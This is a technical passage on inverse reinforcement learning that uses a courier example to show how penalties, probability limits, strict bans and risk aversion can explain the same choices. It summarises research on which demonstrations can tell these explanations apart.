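This wouldn't work for the courier. To find the weight on an entry, the learner has to add the weight times the probability of ending in the zone to the weight times the probability of a safe trip. But a safe trip has no entry to penalize, so the second product has no effect on any choice. The separation is more promising when a feature matters in every outcome, as the distance to the car in front does.

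### When only the worst case counts

As β gets smaller, the size of the risk matters less to the courier. At β = 0.001, it needs a gain of 20 for any risk of 0.001 or more. In the limit, at β = 0, it needs a gain of more than 20 even if the risk is one in a million. If every trip on offer gains 5, this courier refuses any positive risk, exactly as the strictly constrained one does.

It still takes the short route if the gain is large enough. At a gain of 21 it does so even at a risk of 0.9, because the worst result there is 21 − 20 = 1, which beats the long route's 0. Every coherent risk measure makes the same choice, because coherent risk measures are monotonic. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) uses the standard definition of first-order stochastic dominance, in which option X dominates option Y if, for every level of return, X is no more likely than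 Y to end at or below it. This is equivalent to X having at least as high an expected utility as Y for every utility that never decreases. At a gain of 21 the short route dominates the long one, so its expected utility is at least as high for every such utility.

A refusal at a gain of 21 therefore rules out all these kinds of risk aversion if the learner knows that the loss is 20. If the learner has to infer the loss too, a loss of 30 with a small β explains the refusal. The loss would have to be infinite to reproduce a ban on every possible trip, but for a finite list of trips, a loss larger than every gain is enough when β is 0.

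### From a penalty to a limit on probability

The match with a probability limit at a gain of 4 was for a single trip. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove a more general result for tasks with many steps. They aim to train safe agents, but their theorems are also relevant to what a learner can infer from watching such an agent.

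Adding the cost accumulated so far to the state lets the agent take it into account. Suppose the courier makes two trips a day at g = 5 and p = 0.02, and incurs a penalty of 400 only if it enters the zone twice. It takes the short route first. If that trip was safe, it takes the short route again, because a single entry carries no penalty. If it entered the zone, a second short trip would be worth 5 − 0.02 × 400 = −3 on average, so it takes the long route. A learner who looked only at the second trips would see the courier sometimes take the short route and sometimes the long one under apparently identical conditions.

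Let D be the total cost of a run, and let B be the level above which the run counts as a violation. In the first version of the method, a violating run receives a penalty of λD, and other runs receive none. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary unconstrained problem. By Theorem 3.2, when λ is infinite, the best policy never exceeds B on any run that can happen, and it earns the most reward of all such policies, provided there are any. This is the strict constraint, applied to the total cost of a run.

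A finite λ can be enough to keep the agent within a weaker limit. Let V₀ be the most reward available without any constraint and V₁ the most available to a policy that never violates. The penalized agent must average at least V₁ after penalties, since it could have followed the policy that earns V₁ without any. Its reward before penalties is at most V₀, so its average penalty is at most V₀ − V₁. Each violating run incurs a penalty of more than λB, so the probability of a violation is at most (V₀ − V₁)/(λB). Any λ of at least (V₀ − V₁)/(αB) therefore keeps this probability at or below α (Theorem 3.6). Theorem 3.5 gives a similar bound for a limit on the average cost.

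These two theorems show only that the agent respects the limit. It may be much more cautious than the limit requires, and so earn less than the best policy that stays within the limit.

Theorem 3.7 goes further by changing the penalty to a fixed amount K for each violating run, however large the violation. The agent now maximizes

E[reward] − K · Pr(D > B)

Let α be the probability of a violation under the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. If another policy earned more reward with a violation probability of at most α, it would also score higher on that objective, which contradicts the first policy being optimal. The penalized-reward agent's policy is therefore also optimal for a chance-constrained agent with limit α. As the penalty K grows, α goes to zero.

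In Theorem 3.8, the penalty for a violating run is λ(D − B), proportional to how far the run exceeds the threshold B. The same argument shows that the resulting policy is optimal under some limit on the expected excess, E[(D − B)⁺], where the plus sign means that runs below B count as zero. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint, but it differs from CVaR as defined above. The expected excess uses a fixed threshold and averages over all runs, while CVaR averages over a fixed fraction of the runs, whatever value of D that fraction starts at.

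For example, suppose B = 5. Under one policy, 98 of 100 runs do no damage and two do 10 units. Under another, 98 runs do 5 units and two do 10. The expected excess over B is 0.1 in both cases, but the average damage in the worst 5% of runs (CVaR with β = 0.05) is 4 under the first policy and 7 under the second. CVaR is still never more than B plus the expected excess divided by β, which here is 5 + 0.1/0.05 = 7.

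### Why the converse can fail

Theorems 3.7 and 3.8 derive a limit from a penalty, so a learner can also explain anything a penalized-reward agent does in one environment by a limit on the probability of a violation. The limit depends on the environment. With K = 400 and p = 0.02, the courier's choices fit a limit of 0 when the gain is 5 and a limit of 0.02 when the gain is 10.

Jiang and colleagues don't prove the converse, and it can fail if the agent can't randomize. Suppose the courier has a third, middle route that gains 1 with a risk of 0.01, while the short route gains 5 with a risk of 0.02. A chance-constrained courier with a limit of 0.01 on the chosen route takes the middle one. No penalty K would produce the same choice. The middle route beats the long one only if 1 > 0.01K, which requires K to be below 100, but it beats the short one only if 1 − 0.01K > 5 − 0.02K, which requires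 K to be above 400.

CVaR can't explain why the courier takes the middle route either, whatever the values of β and L. Doubling the risk from 0.01 to 0.02 at most doubles the penalty the courier assigns to it. So if the penalty on the middle route is less than 1, the penalty on the short route is less than 2, and the short route is worth more than 3.

The middle route is a good choice only because the courier has to pick one route. If the limit applied to the average over trips, the courier would earn more at the same overall risk by taking the short route on some trips and the long route on others, and the implied price would again be 250.

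Jiang and colleagues tested their method on limits on average cost and expected excess. They did not test it on chance constraints, for which they found no existing method to compare with. They warn that the penalty may need tuning for each environment, as one would expect if the same limit implies different prices in different environments.

### Risk aversion as a curved utility

Economists often describe risk aversion with a utility function instead of a risk measure. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, bring this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. Their demonstrator chooses the policy that maximizes

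E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The utility U is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. A straight line gives a risk-neutral agent. If U is concave, so that each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. If U is convex, the agent seeks risk.

Because U applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a person chooses between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Many people would take the gamble more readily with 1,000 euros already in their wallet than with none, and most participants in Lazzati and Metelli's small study let their choices depend on past rewards. An agent with a limit on accumulated cost also changes its behavior with its history,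 so a learner can't conclude from such a change that there is a limit.

A single refusal puts equivalent bounds on a utility function and a penalty. If an entry costs 20, the short route at g = 5 ends at 5 or −15. We scale utility so that U(0) = 0 and U(5) = 5. At p = 0.02, the courier refuses if 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × U(−15) is at most 0, so U(−15) must be −245 or lower. A penalized-reward courier with penalty K values the bad outcome at 5 − K, which is −245 or lower when K is at least 250, the same bound as in the first comparison.

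Utilities can also explain choices that a price and CVaR can't. Suppose the courier's utility equals its reward up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger reward. (A very slight upward slope above 1 would make the utility strictly increasing without changing the result.) With a loss of 20, the middle route has an expected utility of 0.80 and the short route 0.68, so the courier takes the middle route, as the chance-constrained courier does.

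Lazzati and Metelli's Example 4.1 shows how little one choice reveals about a utility, even when the reward is known. The first action leads to a total of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. The second leads to 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The demonstrator chooses the first action, although its average is 1.35 and the other's is 1.40. This is optimal if

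0.1 U(2) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.4 U(1) ≥ 0.8 U(1.5) + 0.2 U(1)

Since U(2) = 2, the condition reduces to U(1.5) ≤ ⅔(1 + U(1)). This puts U(1.5) below the straight line from U(1) to U(2), so neither a straight line nor a concave curve can satisfy it. The demonstrator therefore can't be risk-neutral, and must have some taste for risk between 1 and 2. But U(1) = 0.2 with U(1.5) = 0.3 and U(1) = 1.5 with U(1.5) = 1.6 both satisfy the condition. In the second case, the demonstrator would turn down many gambles that could leave it with less than 1.

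### A worst case that is also a utility

Exponential utilities connect the two descriptions of risk. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, work with convex risk measures, a broader family that doesn't require positive homogeneity. One of them is the entropic risk measure:

ρ(Z) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)] = max over q of (E_q[Z] − (1/θ) H(q | p))

The left-hand formula ranks options by an exponential utility, where a larger θ > 0 means more risk aversion. The right-hand formula is again a worst case over probabilities. The relative entropy H(q | p) measures how far q departs from the true distribution p. CVaR caps the reweighting, while the entropic measure allows any amount but penalizes it.

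With a loss of 20 and θ = 0.2, the courier acts as if an entry carried a penalty of about 268 when the risk is tiny. At p = 0.02 it needs a gain of 3.6, which corresponds to a penalty of 182, and at p = 0.05 the corresponding penalty falls to 130. A learner could detect this gradual decline at risks where the CVaR courier still behaves exactly as it would under a fixed penalty. If the loss doubles to 40, the gain needed at p = 0.02 rises more than fivefold, to 20.5, whereas for the CVaR courier it only doubles.

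### No trace without randomness

None of these forms of risk aversion has any effect when nothing is uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli prove (Proposition 3.2) that if transitions are deterministic, an agent with any allowed utility has the same optimal policies as a risk-neutral agent with the same reward. Without randomness, each sequence of actions has one known total reward, and since the utility U is strictly increasing, the sequence with the highest total also has the highest utility. Coherent risk measures also have no effect without uncertainty, because their axioms make the risk of a sure loss equal to the loss itself.

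In a deterministic world, p is always 0 or 1. The risk-averse courier with a loss of 20 then takes a short cut through the zone when the gain exceeds 20, whatever its β, and so does a risk-neutral courier with a penalty of 20. Couriers with a limit of 0.01 on each trip, a limit of 0.5 or a ban all refuse every trip that is certain to enter the zone. Deterministic demonstrations can therefore help distinguish a courier that weighs entry against the gain from one that refuses to enter, but they can't show whether the first is risk-averse or whether the second would accept a low probability of entry.

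### Inferring risk attitudes from drivers

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues introduced inverse reinforcement learning with coherent risk measures in 2017, and Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended it the following year. They preferred coherent measures to utilities partly because of the Ellsberg paradox. In the paradox, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins 10 dollars. No utility for 10 dollars explains both choices, but a set of probabilities can. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.4 for either color, compared with 0.5 in the first urn.

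If the costs are known, their method infers the set Q. It starts with every possible distribution and removes those that each observed action rules out. The courier's choices also constrain Q. If the courier takes the short route for a gain of 5 when the loss is 20, no distribution in Q gives the zone a probability above 0.25. If the courier refuses, at least one distribution gives it a probability of 0.25 or more. If the learner assumes CVaR, a refusal at p = 0.02 means that β is at most 0.08.

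Singh and colleagues prove that the remaining set eventually predicts the demonstrator's actions exactly, if the demonstrations cover the relevant states densely and the costs are strictly convex in the action. Strict convexity requires actions that vary continuously, such as steering, so the theorem doesn't cover a choice between two routes.

For tasks with several steps, they fit the set and the cost weights together by maximum likelihood and tested this version on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant used a steering wheel and pedals to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four possible maneuvers but not their probabilities. They practiced for about a minute, then drove for one minute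 to provide the training data and another to provide the test data.

The team compared their risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that used the same six cost features. Averaged over 51 test segments, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, with 2.6% to 22.0% less error. It predicted forward speed relative to the leader better for nine participants, with up to 23.1% less error.

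The gain over the risk-neutral model in predicting distance was largest for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind. That participant's fitted set gave braking a probability between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the true value was 0.3. The gain was smallest for a participant who stayed about three car lengths away and whose fitted set showed no clear bias, so the risk-neutral model already predicted the distance well.

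Singh and colleagues conclude that changing the cost weights is not enough to explain such differences. For the most cautious participant, both models had very similar weights, but the risk-sensitive one predicted much better. This is good evidence against a risk-neutral driver with those six features. It is weaker evidence against a price in general, because the team fixed each feature's shape in advance, and a steeper penalty for coming close might have captured some of the same caution. The fit also cannot separate risk aversion from a mistaken belief, because after a minute or two of driving, the participant may have thought that the leader braked more often than it did.

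A second participant makes the fitted probabilities even harder to interpret. The model predicted this driver's cautious braking well, but it assigned a very low probability to the leader braking and a wide range to the leader accelerating. A driver who feared a collision should have worried more about the leader braking than accelerating.

More recent methods handle the ambiguity by fixing either the attitude to risk or the reward and learning the other. Wu and colleagues choose the risk measure beforehand, by default CVaR with β = 0.05, and learn a distribution of rewards for each action. If the demonstrator's true β is different, the learned rewards must shift to compensate. Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and learn the utility, and they show that demonstrations from several environments can narrow the range of possible utilities. In robotics, *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk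 Fields* (2025) infers how risky a place is from the regions people avoid and the detours they take, but a ban could produce the same behavior.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) trains a learner to copy the demonstrator's whole distribution of total rewards, without specifying a risk measure. In the main version, the learner knows the reward. If the copy is within a distance ε of the original, its mean is off by at most ε and its CVaR by at most ε/β. At β = 0.05, the bound on the CVaR error is 20 times the bound on the mean error, for the same reason that the courier's penalty looked 20 times as large as its loss.

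## What a finite set of demonstrations can rule out

A penalty, a limit, a ban and risk aversion can all lead to the same choices, but even a short record of trips usually excludes some versions of each. The risks the courier accepts exclude more than the ones it refuses. A single accepted risk can refute a ban, which no number of refusals can prove. How much the learner can infer from an accepted risk depends on whether it knows the transition probabilities.

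### When the learner knows the risks

Suppose the courier takes the short route once, at g = 5 and p = 0.004, and arrives without entering the zone. If the learner knows p, this trip refutes the strict ban even without a violation, because a strictly constrained courier never takes a route with a positive risk. The trip also excludes every per-trip limit below 0.004 and every penalty above 5/0.004 = 1,250. The refusal at g = 5 and p = 0.02 had already put the limit below 0.02 and the penalty at 250 or more. Together, the two trips leave limits from 0.004 up to 0.02 and penalties from 250 to 1,250.

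The same comparison works for a longer record. If the courier refused a profitable trip that was no riskier than one it accepted, no fixed limit on risk per trip can explain the record. If it refused a trip that offered more gain per unit of risk than one it accepted, no fixed penalty on risk can explain it. The comparison should leave out refusals of short cuts that gain nothing, since every explanation predicts them.

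These refutations assume that the courier knew the risk and meant to take the route. A courier who thought the short route was safe may still be obeying a ban. A single wrong turn in the data can also keep a learner from detecting a ban. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the learner can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, and otherwise it may infer a less restrictive one. The accepted trip rules out a ban on every route that might end in the zone, but not a ban on driving into the zone on purpose.

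### When the learner has to estimate them

If the learner doesn't know p, it has to estimate the risk from what happened on the trips. Suppose the courier took the short route n times and never entered the zone. If the trips are independent, a route with risk p produces such a record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives the record at least a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

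which is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the risk. Sixty clean trips exclude only risks above about 4.9%. It takes 299 to exclude a risk of 1%, and about 3,000 to exclude 0.1%.

A record without violations can't establish that the courier obeys a ban, because the risk could still be above zero. If the risk were 0.4% per trip, a hundred short trips would pass without a violation about two times in three. A violation proves that the risk was above zero, so if the courier knew about the risk, the courier was not obeying a ban.

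Only trips on the short route count toward n. A courier that always refuses that route provides no data about the route's risk, so the learner has to get the probabilities from a map, a simulator or other drivers. Pooling trips over several routes doesn't solve the problem, because the bound then applies to the average risk. If 290 trips were perfectly safe and ten carried a 5% risk each, the record would still have a 60% chance of being clean.

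### Reading absence as prohibition

Most methods for inferring constraints also draw conclusions from what the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry look for the ban that removes the most probable unobserved behavior without removing any demonstration. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends this approach to random transitions and to limits on probability. Each dangerous state x has a limit ψ(x), and an action is allowed only if its probability of leading directly to x is at most ψ(x). A limit of 0 is a ban, and a limit of 1 has no effect.

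Their demonstrator chooses somewhat randomly among the allowed actions:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the allowed actions. Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the expected V of the next state, and forbidden actions have probability zero. A new constraint removes terms from the sum and so lowers V. McPherson and colleagues show that the likelihood of every demonstration that is still allowed then rises by the same factor, exp(V before − V after), with both values of V taken at the starting state. A constraint that excludes even one demonstration has a likelihood of zero. The method adds the remaining constraint with the largest factor to the model, then repeats the search.

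Lowering a limit therefore reduces the likelihood only if it excludes something the demonstrator did. So the method sets ψ(x) at the highest probability of reaching x that the demonstrator accepted, or slightly above if a lower limit would leave some neighboring state with no allowed action. If the riskiest short trip in the courier's record had p = 0.004, the corresponding limit would be 0.004. Even if the true limit were 0.01, the estimate could rise only if the courier accepted a higher risk.

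The test used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world, where the agent could move in eight directions and tried to minimize distance. Each move had a 0.1 probability of going in one of the other seven directions instead. By the fifth step, the method had recovered the true constraints that the demonstrations could reveal. The remaining true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrations covered, and the sixth step instead added a false one on the edge of that area. The first three additions raised the likelihood sharply, but the gains fell off after the fourth, and a learner could use that drop as a signal to stop.

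The test doesn't show whether the method can learn how much risk a demonstrator tolerates, because the team fixed every limit at 0.25, for both the demonstrator and the candidates. The slip probabilities would have made that limit hard to recover anyway. Moving toward a forbidden cell enters it with probability 0.9, and moving in any other direction enters it with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014, so any limit from 0.014 up to 0.9 allows the same moves. The rule for choosing the tightest limit would have given 0.014 instead of 0.25.

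The courier example shows how strongly this kind of inference depends on which rival explanations the model includes. Suppose the only rival to a ban is a courier who follows the known reward, with no penalty, and whose odds of taking a route worth 5 more are e⁵ to 1. That courier would refuse the short route less than 1% of the time, so a single refusal favors a ban by 149 to 1. If the rival is instead a courier with K = 400, for whom the short route is worth −3, the same refusal favors a ban by only 1.05 to 1. A maximum-likelihood learner chooses the ban in both cases.

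Current methods still treat missing behavior as evidence of a constraint. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove that any alternative worth more than the demonstrator's path must break the constraint. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal and that the learner evaluates alternatives using the true dynamics and the true value of what follows. In practice, the method makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions, simulates the results with a learned model and treats any that earn more than the demonstration as violations. The researchers don't expect the proof's conditions to hold exactly and use the result as a guide.

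On five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also learned from recorded data. For tasks where the learner knows the form of the constraint but not the position of its boundary, Zhang and colleagues used a separate method that needs no simulated alternatives. It chooses the position that brings the demonstration closest to meeting the conditions for optimality. For a half cheetah, it put the boundary at −2.98, where the true value was −3. For an ant, it gave −2.05 instead of −3, an error they link to demonstrations that fit the conditions less well. All of these tasks had a real constraint. The proof's reasoning would not apply to a courier with a penalized reward, because the short route earns more reward than the long one and the courier avoids it only because of the penalty.

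Other recent methods differ in how strictly they use the same evidence. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) learns one set of constraints shared by demonstrators with different preferences. It considers only states that none of them visited, so a single visit by any demonstrator rules a state out as a constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) assigns lower values, on average, to actions in states outside the demonstrations, because their safety is uncertain, but does not ban them.

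*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) gives a more careful way to decide which parts of a demonstration are informative. For each step, the method checks whether the known costs and constraints alone could explain it. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be active there, and the method can also infer which way its boundary faces. At every other step, the learner knows only that the demonstrator satisfied the constraint. The check can miss an active constraint when the demonstrator is at the boundary but has nothing to gain by crossing it. The robot then plans paths that satisfy the learned constraint with a chosen probability, which reflects the learner's uncertainty about the boundary, not a risk the demonstrator accepted.

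### Mistakes that never happen

A demonstrator that chooses somewhat randomly should occasionally take an option it dislikes, but never one it considers forbidden. A long run of refusals is therefore evidence for a ban. How strong the evidence is depends on the temperature τ, which measures how random the choices are. It is the same quantity as the entropy weight in the earlier examples. If the short route's net value is v, the courier takes it with probability

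1 / (1 + exp(−v/τ))

For a courier with K = 400, v is −3 when g = 5 and p = 0.02. The table compares this courier with one that obeys a ban, after 60 refusals in a row.

| Temperature | Chance of a short trip | Chance of 60 refusals | Odds for a ban | Refusals needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.0006% | 177,000 to 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 5.4% | 18 to 1 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 86% | 1.2 to 1 | about 1,210 |
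| 0.25 | 0.0006% | 99.96% | 1.0004 to 1 | about 490,000 |

A record with no violations is stronger evidence of a hard prohibition, rather than a penalty, if the courier is careless, because a careless courier deterred only by a penalty would have broken the rule by now. At a temperature of 0.5, the courier is more careful, so the same 60 refusals provide almost no evidence.

A learner can't infer the temperature from the refusals, because how often a courier refuses depends only on v/τ. A courier with K = 325 at a temperature of 0.5 takes the short route 4.7% of the time, and so does one with K = 550 at a temperature of 2. Scobee and Sastry leave the temperature out of their formulas by assuming the scale of the reward already accounts for it. Doubling all the rewards and penalties has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a learner that gets this scale wrong by a factor of two could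 mistake odds of 1.2 to 1 for 18 to 1.

A wrong temperature does less harm when the learner is only inferring a reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for this kind of random choice, a learner with the wrong temperature still infers a reward that ranks policies correctly. The result does not extend to other mistakes about how the demonstrator chooses. If the learner also considers a ban as a possible explanation, the temperature affects which explanation it accepts.

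Choices unrelated to the forbidden zone can help estimate the temperature. Suppose the courier made 200 recorded trips, each time choosing between two safe routes whose values differed by 1. At a temperature of 1 it should take the worse route about 54 times, and at 0.5 about 24 times. Applying this estimate near the zone assumes that the courier is equally careful everywhere. If it is more careful near the zone, the estimate will make its refusals look like stronger evidence for a ban than they are.

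### Averaging over what the learner doesn't know

A Bayesian learner can assign probabilities to several temperatures and average over them. In the courier's case, suppose temperatures of 1 and 0.5 are equally likely beforehand. The average chance of 60 refusals under K = 400 is then about 46%, so the odds for a ban are 2.2 to 1. The lower temperature contributes most of the 46%, because the refusals are much more likely at that temperature.

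If the penalty is also unknown, the result depends even more on the learner's initial assumptions. Suppose the temperature is fixed at 1 and the learner initially gives K = 400 and K = 1,000 equal probability. More data would eliminate K = 400 but could hardly separate K = 1,000 from a ban, because at K = 1,000 the courier practically never takes the short route. The odds for a ban therefore stay near 2 to 1 even after thousands of refusals.

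*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced a method that infers a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best one, and can use imperfect demonstrations in stochastic environments. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian approach to a robot helping a partner whose physical limits it doesn't know. The helper first watches the partner carry an object with another robot. It then calculates how probable both robots' actions were under each candidate set of limits, averaging over the robots' unknown temperatures.

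Ye and colleagues recognize that an action the partner didn't take may have been impossible or just unnecessary. The other robot's actions help distinguish these cases, because that robot has to compensate for what the partner can't do. In simulations with two fixed robot arms, using both robots' actions roughly halved the error in the inferred limits compared with using only the partner's. The error was 0.031 after one demonstration and 0.019 after two, four and eight, on a scale where 0 is perfect. With arms on mobile bases, it fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight.

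These results come from favorable conditions. The helper knew the robots' goals, their dynamics and how they chose actions, and its finite list of candidates included the true limits. Every candidate was a physical limit, so the helper could learn which limit its partner had but could not test whether a penalty would explain the partner's behavior better. A 99% posterior probability for one constraint is little evidence against a penalty if the learner never considered penalties.

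### What the sample guarantees cover

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that practitioners want a measure of confidence in an inferred constraint before they use it. Some methods have a theorem for how many demonstrations they need, but the theorem may guarantee something other than finding the right explanation.

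In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, none larger than R in absolute value, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Theorem 5.1 says that the learner needs

N = (32R²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ)

demonstrations, rounded up, each at least ln(ε/8R)/ln γ steps long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy for the learned reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε, measured by the demonstrator's own reward and regularization. With ten features, R = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, this comes to 19,173 demonstrations of 86 steps. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes 100 times as many demonstrations.

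The theorem guarantees good behavior in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but not that the learned reward is close to the true one. In the earlier example with the 75% cap, a reward gap of 1,000 could satisfy the guarantee as well as the true gap of 2, if the learner's set of rewards included both. The learner could also leave out the limit and fit a penalized reward to the same data. If some reward in its set makes the demonstrator optimal without a limit, the theorem applies again, and the learner has a guarantee for each explanation but no reason to prefer either.

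Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm CATY-UL tests explanations one at a time, each stated as a utility function. For each environment in the data, it estimates the expected utility the demonstrator achieved and the most that any policy could have achieved. It then adds up the gaps between the two across environments, accepts the utility function if the total is at most a threshold Δ, and rejects it otherwise.

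With enough data, the algorithm is very likely to accept every utility whose gap is at most Δ − ε and reject every utility whose gap exceeds Δ + ε. It may accept or reject utilities with gaps between these values. Setting Δ = 0 is therefore a mistake, because estimation error could make the algorithm reject the true utility. With Δ = ε, it keeps every utility under which the demonstrator was optimal and rejects those with a gap above 2ε.

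We can apply the same test to the courier's penalty. If the courier always refuses at g = 5 and p = 0.02, a penalty K below 250 leaves a gap of 5 − 0.02K. With Δ = ε = 0.5, the test accepts every K from 250 up and rejects every K below 200, but has no guarantee for the values in between. Random mistakes add to the gap. A courier with K = 400 and a temperature of 1 takes the short route 4.7% of the time and loses 3 each time, so even its true penalty has a gap of 0.14, which the threshold must be large enough to allow.

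The number of demonstrations required to evaluate a single proposed utility grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. To classify a whole set of utilities correctly, the number grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many. The algorithm also needs samples of the transitions to estimate what the best policy could have achieved. The theorem covers only utilities whose slope stays below a known bound, which excludes the infinite loss that would represent a ban.

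Their other algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, looks for one utility that fits. It starts with a guess, finds the best policy for it and compares that policy's distribution of total rewards with the demonstrator's. It then adjusts the utility to favor the totals that the demonstrator reached more often than the policy did, and repeats. Theorem 5.2 guarantees, with high probability, a utility whose gap is at most ε, but many others may fit equally well. When Lazzati and Metelli ran the algorithm on their study participants' choices, it converged fastest with very large adjustments, whatever the starting guess. They attribute this partly to the large number of utilities that fit choices from a single environment. In simulations with several environments, smaller adjustments could work better because fewer utilities fit all of the data.

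## Testing with changed stakes and changed transition noise

More trips at g = 5 and p = 0.02 would only repeat a choice that all four couriers make. To tell the couriers apart, the learner has to change the trip, most simply by changing the gain g on the short route or the probability p of ending up in the zone. Lazzati and Metelli prove that changing either one can be enough to separate rival utility functions. They construct a task in which two utilities explain the same demonstrations but share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities change. In a second task, changing the reward has the same effect.

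### Gain, then risk, then both

The learner first fixes the risk and raises the gain to see whether the courier switches to the short route. At p = 0.02, the penalized-reward courier (K = 400) and the risk-averse courier (worst 5%, loss 20) both switch when the gain passes 8. The chance-constrained courier (limit 0.01) and the strictly constrained courier never switch. At p = 0.005, the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers switch when the gain passes 2, the chance-constrained courier switches for any positive gain, and the strictly constrained courier still never switches.

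Next, the learner fixes the gain g and raises the risk p until the courier returns to the long route. At g = 5, the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers switch back at p = 0.0125 and the chance-constrained courier switches back just above 0.01, so a learner with coarse data could easily confuse them. At g = 10, the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers accept risks up to 0.025, while the chance-constrained courier still accepts no more than 0.01.

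To separate the penalized-reward courier from the risk-averse one, the learner has to raise both the gain and the risk, because the couriers' gain thresholds differ only when the risk is above 0.05. Above that level, the risk-averse courier's threshold stays at 20, but the penalized-reward courier's keeps rising and reaches 40 at p = 0.10. At a gain of 25, the risk-averse courier therefore accepts any risk, while the penalized-reward courier accepts risks only up to 0.0625.

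The table shows which couriers take the short route at three gains and three risks.

| | p = 0.005 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5 | all but the strictly constrained | none | none |
| g = 10 | all but the strictly constrained | penalized-reward, risk-averse | none |
| g = 25 | all but the strictly constrained | penalized-reward, risk-averse | risk-averse |

Three of these trips are enough to give each courier a different record: g = 10 at p = 0.02, g = 5 at p = 0.005, and g = 25 at p = 0.10. Two trips are never enough. The chance-constrained and strictly constrained couriers can choose differently only when the risk is 0.01 or less, and at such risks the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers always make the same choice as each other. Any trip that separates the first two therefore leaves three couriers with the same choice, and one more trip with two routes can't distinguish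 all three.

If the couriers choose somewhat randomly, a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. At a temperature of 1, the penalized-reward courier refuses the short route at g = 10 and p = 0.02 about 12% of the time, although it is worth 2 more than the long one. The chance-constrained courier never takes the short route. One acceptance therefore rules out the limit, but the learner needs several refusals for strong evidence against the penalized reward, since the penalized-reward courier refuses three times in a row about 0.2% of the time.

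### When the learner doesn't know the settings

These trips separate four couriers whose settings are known. A learner that also has to infer the penalty, the limit or the loss may find that another kind of courier, with different settings, gives the same answers. The next table combines each courier's answers on the three trips with the original refusal at g = 5 and p = 0.02, and lists every fixed penalty and every limit per trip that would fit them.

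| Courier | g = 10, p = 0.02 | g = 5, p = 0.005 | g = 25, p = 0.10 | Penalties that fit | Limits that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized-reward | short | short | long | 250 to 500 | none |
| Risk-averse | short | short | short | 250 exactly | none |
| Chance-constrained | long | short | long | 500 to 1,000 | 0.005 up to 0.02 |
| Strictly constrained | long | long | long | 1,000 or more | below 0.005 |

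No limit fits the penalized-reward or risk-averse courier, because both accept at g = 10 a risk that they refused at g = 5. One penalty, K = 250, still fits the risk-averse courier, but only by coincidence. A courier with that penalty would be indifferent between the routes both at g = 5 with p = 0.02 and at g = 25 with p = 0.10, so it could refuse the first and accept the second. Offering g = 24 instead of 25 removes the coincidence.

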